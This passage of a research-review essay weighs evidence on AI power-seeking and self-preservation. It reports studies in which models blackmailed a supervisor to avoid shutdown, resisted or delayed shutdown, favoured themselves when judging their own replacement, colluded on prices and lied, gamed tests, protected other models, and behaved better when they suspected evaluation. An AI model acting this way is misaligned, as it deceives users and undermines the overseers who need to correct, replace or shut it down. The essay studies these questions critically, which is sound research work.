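However, the people who bought this software may have hoped that it would raise prices, so the field studies are again confounded by the motives of a firm's staff. The simulations avoid this problem, but their programs can only choose a price. Because the programs cannot hire a lobbyist or buy a rival, the simulations cannot show whether an agent with more options would seek power.

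### If institutions stop needing people

People still do most of the work in firms and governments, which may be one reason these institutions serve people as well as they do. In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop this idea into a warning about "gradual disempowerment". A state that depends on its workers' taxes has the same reason as Olson's stationary bandit to treat them well, and it would lose much of that reason if most of its revenue came from taxing AI profits.

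Competition would make the change hard to resist, because firms that kept people in jobs that machines did better would lose business to firms that replaced them. The successful firms could then use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. People could thus permanently lose control of their civilisation even if no AI system sought power.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson replies that people could lose their wages without losing power, because they would still own the capital. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to human owners, and if they earned wages, governments could tax them. Davidson expects this to concentrate power in a few people but not to disempower everyone. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and these leaders would be few enough to coordinate. He guesses that everyone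 losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

One reply in the paper's defense is that formal ownership is not the same as control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has little say in how the government spends them. Another reader objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. If the comparison holds, people might notice that they were losing power and fight back.

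Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a broader version of this objection. He argues that stories of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the protests, political movements and conflicts that new technologies provoke. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but resistance could fail or cause its own disaster.

Much depends on whether people can act together in time. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors says the crux is whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter. If several small states in an arms race each had an excellent AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might try to outmanoeuvre one another with binding threats that make a settlement impossible.

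If Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions serve people because they depend on human participation, the history of corporations is less reassuring than it looks, since it covers only corporations that needed human workers and customers.

### Firms staffed by AI

A firm run mostly by AI would show how an organisation behaves without human employees. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built two small versions of such a firm in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. One was a consultancy in which AI agents played the managers, specialists and interns and emailed each other, and the other was a software team of AI agents.

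The consultancy received ten business problems based on real cases in which American regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. The software team built a news recommender and a system to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget. In the news task, false stories attracted more views. Shen and colleagues also gave these tasks to a single copy of the same model.

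The organisations did better business and behaved less ethically. The table shows how much working in an organisation changed the scores, which run from 0 to 1, for two versions of Anthropic's Claude:

| Task | Business score, Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Opus 4.1 | Business score, Opus 4.5 | Ethics score, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommender | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
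| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Another AI model graded the consultancy's proposals, but human raters who judged 74 of them without knowing their source also rated the organisations' work as less ethical. About a fifth of the ethics gap in the consultancy tasks arose because single agents refused the job more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. The rest of the gap remained when Shen and colleagues compared only the proposals that tackled the problem.

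Dividing the work seems to have removed much of the restraint. An agent that only had to prepare financial projections tended not to consider whether the plan would hurt anyone. Agents with broader roles sometimes objected, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them. The agent that wrote the final proposal therefore heard mostly from those who had cooperated. Google's protesters had more influence than the objecting agents because the company needed them and the public could hear them.

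The experiment shows that an organisation can behave worse than its members would on their own, so restraint among the staff does not guarantee restraint in the firm. However, the gap between organisation and individual nearly disappeared with the newer Claude in two of the three kinds of task, and Shen and colleagues found little or no ethics gap with the GPT models they tried. They measured how agents pursued an assigned business goal, and did not test whether the organisations tried to gain power for themselves.

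Researchers could test for power-seeking by giving identical firms staffed only by AI different goals, such as making a profit, curing malaria or running a library. They could do the same with copies of a single system. If all the firms tried to acquire more money, computing power and influence than their work required, human greed could not be the direct cause, although the models might have learned something like it from human writing.

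Lawyers are already discussing how AI-run firms could enter the real economy. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form for them called the "A-corp" and considers the objection that successful A-corps would accumulate resources and hasten people's disempowerment. It replies that AI will become important to the economy anyway, and that people will still be able to vote, redistribute income and regulate AI. This is reassuring only if governments keep responding to voters once they no longer need voters' work, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

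## Experiments on language models trained on human text

Language models train on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about ambition, rivalry and the fear of death, so human motives might enter even a firm staffed only by AI. If the models acquire these motives, studies of people are a better guide to them than to a machine that learned everything from scratch. But experiments on such models would then be a poor test of instrumental convergence, because a model that tried to keep its job might only be copying people who do the same.

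### How a language model gets a character

Developers train a language model in two main stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict how books, news articles, forum posts and other documents continue. During post-training, developers reinforce the replies they prefer until the model behaves like a helpful assistant or agent.

Predicting what people will write often requires working out what they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a version of Claude that had only been pre-trained. It continued a story in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. In the continuation, David writes her a lukewarm reference to protect his own ambitions.

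A persona is a character, with traits and goals, that a language model can simulate. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, propose that a model learns a vast range of personas in pre-training, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how this could work. Suppose that after pre-training, a model treats the Assistant as 95% likely to be a conscientious programmer and 5% likely to be a malicious one. A conscientious programmer leaves a serious security flaw in 1% of programs, and a malicious one in 50%. After one training example with such a flaw, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the Assistant is malicious from 5% to 72%. If the user had asked for flawed code, perhaps for a class on computer security, either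 programmer would have supplied it and the probability would have stayed at 5%.

Experiments have found a similar pattern. Models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests later expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, stating that the United States had 38 states. A model trained to talk like the good Terminator of the second film behaved like the murderous one of the first when told that the year was 1984.

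Studies of models' internal workings also support the theory. In one model that had become broadly malicious after narrow training, researchers found a pattern of activity and changed the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening it. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. But Marks and colleagues warn that patterns carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, so they may be overrepresented in what researchers find.

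Models also describe themselves in ways that they must have learned from people or fiction. Claude has explained the human craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors", and while running a vending machine business, it told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, it filled in the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from stories of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training encouraged this goal. The example shows that the model took the goal from such stories, but it is poor evidence that the model was pursuing the goal, because the researchers had already written that it had a secret one.

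### How much the persona explains

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour depends on the Assistant's character. One possibility is that the Assistant is only a mask, and the underlying model has alien goals and could drop the mask to pursue them. Another is that the model is more like an operating system on which the Assistant runs, and has no goals of its own.

One of their experiments fits neither extreme neatly. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin to choose between a task that Claude usually prefers and a harmful one. Claude continued the message 88% of the time with the result that led to the preferred task, and 1% of the time with the other result. Across 50 versions of the message, it usually favoured the preferred task, whereas the same model before post-training gave the two results roughly equal odds.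 Claude was writing the user's words, so post-training had affected more than the Assistant's replies.

Reinforcement learning could also produce goals that do not belong to any persona. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, without training on human games. Marks and colleagues therefore expect that much more post-training would create opportunities for such goals to develop. It seems to them that the theory predicted behaviour as well in 2025 as it had before, even though developers greatly expanded post-training that year.

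Other researchers expect reinforcement learning to increasingly override what models learn by imitating people. If training often rewards an assistant for gathering information and resources in order to be more helpful, the assistant might come to gather them out of habit. The same training could wear away the imitated concern for approval that Byrnes describes. If these researchers are right, human temperament is a better guide to today's chatbots than to future agents trained on years of simulated work.

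Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's motives to be strange from the start. According to Carlsmith's summary in the eighth essay of his series, they argue that current methods produce a tangle of inhuman drives that happen to earn high ratings in training, and that these drives would lead to catastrophe in a much more capable system.

Carlsmith thinks this is partly right but doubts that it dooms us. Natural selection could not make our ancestors care about spreading their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes. Language models learn what honesty and helpfulness mean before post-training begins. This makes it easier to train a model to care about honesty, though understanding honesty does not by itself make the model care about it. He also observes that when current models misbehave, they mostly pursue goals that people can recognise, such as finishing a task.

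His more important reply is that safe motives need not be human-like. An image classifier can recognise cats reliably without seeing them as we do. Similarly, an AI might refuse to seize power for reasons that no person would share. In the example of the employee who could rob her company, a moral objection with a weight of 12 stops her even when her chance of success is 99%. The calculation is the same whether that weight comes from conscience or from an odd aversion to unauthorised transfers.

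An odd aversion is harder to rely on, because people cannot easily predict when it will apply. Carlsmith himself says that trusting smarter-than-human systems with alien drives to reject power "seems extremely dangerous". Under his argument, a model could still be safe without resembling us, but evidence about human restraint would then do little to explain why.

### Four explanations for the same behaviour

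In a simulation that Marks and colleagues mention, Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business with instructions to maximise profits. It colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to reduce its costs. At least four explanations fit this behaviour, and each predicts that a different change would stop it:

| Explanation | Why the model fixed prices | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied human motive | It imitated greedy traders | Training text with less greedy traders |
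| Copied fictional AI | It imitated scheming machines | Training text with better-behaved machines |
| Instrumental reasoning | It worked out that collusion would serve its goal | A goal that collusion does not serve |
| Compliance with the prompt | It took "maximise profits" as permission | A clear instruction to obey the law |

These explanations can also combine. A model may adopt a goal because the prompt assigns it, reason that collusion would help, and then use tactics it learned from accounts of real cartels.

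Researchers who do not test such alternatives may repeat an old mistake. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on "scheming" AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. She may have invented a name, or she may just have signed for the water and then for the bird. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting Nim's signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a jumble of requests for an orange, which he could have produced just by learning that more signing brought more treats.

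Summerfield and colleagues think that AI researchers also rely too much on striking anecdotes, use too few control conditions and describe models in language that presupposes a mind. For example, in one study, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", then showed them that their developers wanted something else. Some models acted unethically to achieve the assigned goal. This may be a dangerous way to follow instructions, but it is weak evidence that a model has ambitions of its own. Summerfield and colleagues do not dismiss scheming, and they note that human text contains plenty of schemes for gaining power that a model could copy.

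### Changing the stories about AI

The most direct way to test for copying is to change the text a model is trained on. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a small language model from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which described AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

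The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions with two possible answers. The bad answer was usually one that would help with many goals, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. The table shows how often each model chose it:

| Pre-training text | Questions that the added documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
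| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Since only the text about AI differed, these results are good evidence that models copy the AI characters they read about. The good examples had a large effect, even on questions the added documents did not cover. The bad examples had a small effect on the questions the documents covered and none on the others, perhaps because ordinary web text already contains many bad AI characters.

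However, random guessing would produce the bad answer half the time, so a rate of 45% does not show a general preference for power. These models were also far less capable than the leading ones, and some may have had trouble recognizing what was at stake.

All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on stories about good AI chose the bad answer 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra stories about bad AI also ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text, so models do not simply come to behave like the AI in their training text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily correct bad behaviour that a model has already learned to represent.

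Filtering stories about AI out of the training data leaves human ambition in the text, so it cannot show whether a model seeks power because it copies human motives or because it reasons that power would help it achieve its goals. Filtering out human motives in the same way would require removing ambition and self-preservation from most novels, histories and newspapers, and the resulting model might know too little about people to be useful. Human motives also confound studies of firms, but they are even harder to remove from language models, since firms can at least replace their staff.

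### What post-training changes

If reinforcement learning encourages instrumental reasoning, models should show more of it as training proceeds. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. Sixteen of these copies received the same 76 scenarios, and another AI model judged whether each reply contained reasoning about actions such as avoiding shutdown, self-replication or deception.

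After the model was trained on example answers, 25% of its replies contained such reasoning. The share rose to 38% after training on preferred and rejected answers, and to 46% early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and coding. It then fell to 12% by the end of reinforcement learning. In a preliminary test of a larger version, the share also fell overall, from 36% after training on example answers to 22% at the end.

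This is evidence against the idea that all reinforcement learning steadily makes models more inclined to seek power. But money and allies do little to help a model solve mathematics problems, so long projects in which resources help would be a fairer test of instrumental convergence.

Alparslan and colleagues checked whether harmful-sounding wording explained the pattern. The wording accounted for little of the variation in scores, and removing its estimated effect left the final fall unchanged. A bigger problem is that a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69% of replies on average, and on 55% at the peak. The researchers also cut off each reply at 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. Models often write longer chains of reasoning after more reinforcement learning, so some of the later replies may have ended before the model reached a decision.

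Other kinds of post-training may have different effects. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites 2023 questionnaires in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. It also cautions that choosing to keep running in a test does not demonstrate a survival motive.

Post-training also makes models more responsive to instructions, which complicates any comparison with the original model. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) added to each prompt a sentence that encouraged or discouraged instrumental behaviour. In the larger of two Qwen3 models, the choice of sentence changed the rate of such behaviour by 35 percentage points before post-training and by 79 points after training to follow instructions. In the smaller model, the difference rose from 42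 to 68 points. A high rate in a finished assistant may therefore reflect the prompt much more than any lasting inclination.

### Resisting shutdown

The most famous experiment on self-preservation, recounted in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026), gave a Claude 4 model access to fictional emails. The emails revealed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. It may have been imitating the human text it was trained on, since a frightened employee or a computer in a thriller might do the same. Or it may have chosen blackmail because it was an effective way to stay in operation, and the researchers had supplied the material for it. This episode alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

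Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes an experiment with better controls. It was a response to reports from Palisade Research that some models had interfered with a shutdown while solving mathematics problems. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of such problems and told it partway through that its next request for a problem would shut it down. They ran each version 1,000 times:

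| Instructions and timing | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems | 7% |
| Solve the problems, but allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| The same, with shutdown taking priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Solve the problems, with shutdown only after they are finished | 100% |

Gemini complied in 7% of runs, but the researchers counted any delay as non-compliance, including an attempt to submit its answers early, so it didn't necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the other 93%. The clearer instructions also produced full compliance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

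These results count strongly against a general drive to survive. A model that copied a human fear of death should have resisted most when it learned that it would be wiped. In the original version, Gemini seems to have been trying to finish the work the user had assigned. It behaved like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, and it was willing to shut down after the last problem, as LeCun predicted the robot would be once it had delivered the coffee.

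A commenter argued that this is still instrumental convergence, because the model recognised that shutdown would obstruct its goal but gave more weight to explicit instructions. Developers cannot list every harmful means in a prompt, and the commenter expects instrumental reasoning to become stronger as models train on longer projects. Another participant replied that resisting shutdown to finish one assigned task is much narrower than a tendency to seek survival whatever the task. The experiment supports the narrower claim but does not settle whether models have the broader tendency.

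Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but he denies that such studies show they would resist when continuing would cause a catastrophe. Gemini would do little harm by solving another mathematics problem, so it had little reason to stop apart from the instruction. An employee who ignores a request to go home because she wants to finish a report might still leave if the building were on fire.

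### Judging one's own replacement

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for a subtler sign of self-preservation. They asked 23 models whether a company should replace its current AI system with one that scored slightly better on average. Each model judged the same 1,000 cases twice, once as the current system and once as its replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the current system when it was in that role but installing the new one when it was the replacement.

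Thirteen of the models gave this inconsistent advice more than 40% of the time. General ability did not explain the differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a version of Grok 4 Fast scored similarly on a difficult science test, but they gave inconsistent advice 3.5% and 78% of the time, respectively. People of equal ability can differ in personality, which confounds comparisons between them, and AI models evidently differ in a similar way.

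The models also judged the cases as neutral outsiders. The models that were inconsistent most often showed the largest difference between this neutral advice and the advice they gave in the role of the current system. Calling the replacement a "competitor" slightly increased the inconsistency in the one pair of models tested, while calling it a fine-tuned version of the current system reduced it. People may similarly object less to being replaced by an heir than by a rival.

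But the models were defending whichever system the prompt told them they were, and a lawyer may argue for either side without caring who wins. The neutral role does not rule out this explanation, because it gave the models no side to argue for. A better control would ask the models to act as a salesperson for each system in turn. If they were just as inconsistent in that role, self-preservation would have little to do with the result.

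Instructions also made a large difference here. One Qwen3 model was inconsistent 77% of the time, but only 32% when the prompt told it to accept replacement. Migliarini and colleagues take the remaining 32% as a sign of a robust aim that competes with instructions. It could also mean that the model had trouble reconciling the instruction with the role it was playing.

Models sometimes protect other models. University of California researchers suggested that models might have learned from human data to protect others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents (Fortune, 2026). When protecting another model doesn't help a model with its own task, the behaviour is hard to explain as instrumental reasoning. But the model could have learned this from stories about robots that stand by one another.

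### Reasoning and cooperation

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so comparing them with other models is a rough test of whether more thought makes a model more selfish. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) makes this comparison in several economic games. In the public goods game, four players each have 100 points and can keep them or put them into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back from that contribution, but everyone ends up with 200 if all four contribute everything and 100 if nobody contributes.

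The prisoner's dilemma has a similar conflict between two players. The table shows how often models cooperated in 100 trials of each game:

| Models, without and with reasoning | Public goods, without | Public goods, with | Prisoner's dilemma, without | Prisoner's dilemma, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 | 95 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100 | 2 | 96 | 3 |
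| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, normal and extended thinking | 99 | 93 | 100 | 96 |

GPT-4o also cooperated less when it was made to reason step by step, so the drop isn't just a difference between products. With 15 steps of reasoning, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o copies earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 copies.

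Li and Shirado compare this with a study in which people who decided quickly were more generous than those who took longer, though other researchers dispute how to interpret that study. The pair suggest that human feedback teaches models to be generous at first, while reasoning methods partly inspired by competitive games make them calculating.

A more mundane explanation is that a model that thinks for longer may recognise the game as a textbook exercise and give the textbook answer. Textbooks use these games to show that a selfish player should not cooperate. The models were told how to earn points but not whether to maximise them. This would also explain why more reasoning usually made models more consistent in Migliarini and colleagues' test, since a textbook on decision-making would recommend the same choice in either role.

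The results are therefore weak evidence that reasoning creates a desire for gain. o1 also punished uncooperative players less often than GPT-4o when doing so meant losing points. It seems to have become less willing to sacrifice points for the group, without trying to dominate anyone. Claude's behavior changed only slightly, which shows that reasoning does not always eliminate cooperation.

### Power-seeking in ordinary work

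*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven leading models on routine work managing a Linux computer, whereas many of these experiments confront a model with a dilemma about its survival or its share of a prize. The study defined power-seeking as any attempt to gain resources, avoid oversight or resist termination beyond what the task required. For example, a model asked to create an account for an auditor would be power-seeking if it also gave itself full administrator rights it did not need.

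The models attempted 2,800 tasks under four sets of conditions. Some prompts threatened to terminate a model that failed too many tests, which gave it a reason to protect itself without telling it to. After correcting for errors by the AI judges, Azarm and colleagues estimated that each model sought power in between 0 and about 5% of cases. As a check, they ran prompts that explicitly called for power-seeking, and the judges detected it every time. The judges therefore probably didn't miss obvious cases, though they may have missed subtle ones.

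These low rates suggest that the dramatic scenarios exaggerate how often current models seek power in everyday use. But a 1% rate could still matter for a system that does millions of tasks. The models gamed the tests or resisted changes to their goals more often than they sought power. Bostrom lists resistance to new goals as an instrumental goal, but Azarm and colleagues classify it separately from power-seeking.

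None of these experiments measured a desire for status. Researchers could adapt the councillor test by giving a model a choice between an impressive title with no new permissions and useful permissions with no title. A model that chose the title would probably be copying people, because a title alone would help with few tasks.

Low rates of power-seeking may also reflect a lack of opportunity, as they do among people. A model that manages a computer for only ten routine tasks has little to gain from extra permissions. Its good behaviour there is weak evidence about its motives, as is the honesty of the employees in Carlsmith's example while theft is risky.

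Models may also behave well because they suspect that somebody is watching. In the shutdown experiment, Gemini often wrote in its reasoning that the situation might be a trick or a puzzle. When Migliarini and colleagues told a Qwen3 reasoning model that it was being evaluated, its rate of inconsistent advice fell from 33% to 20%, although its usual rate also varied a lot between runs. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises may not show how it would behave unobserved, just as Kuwaiti and Norwegian diplomats parked almost equally well in New York after the city began removing plates.
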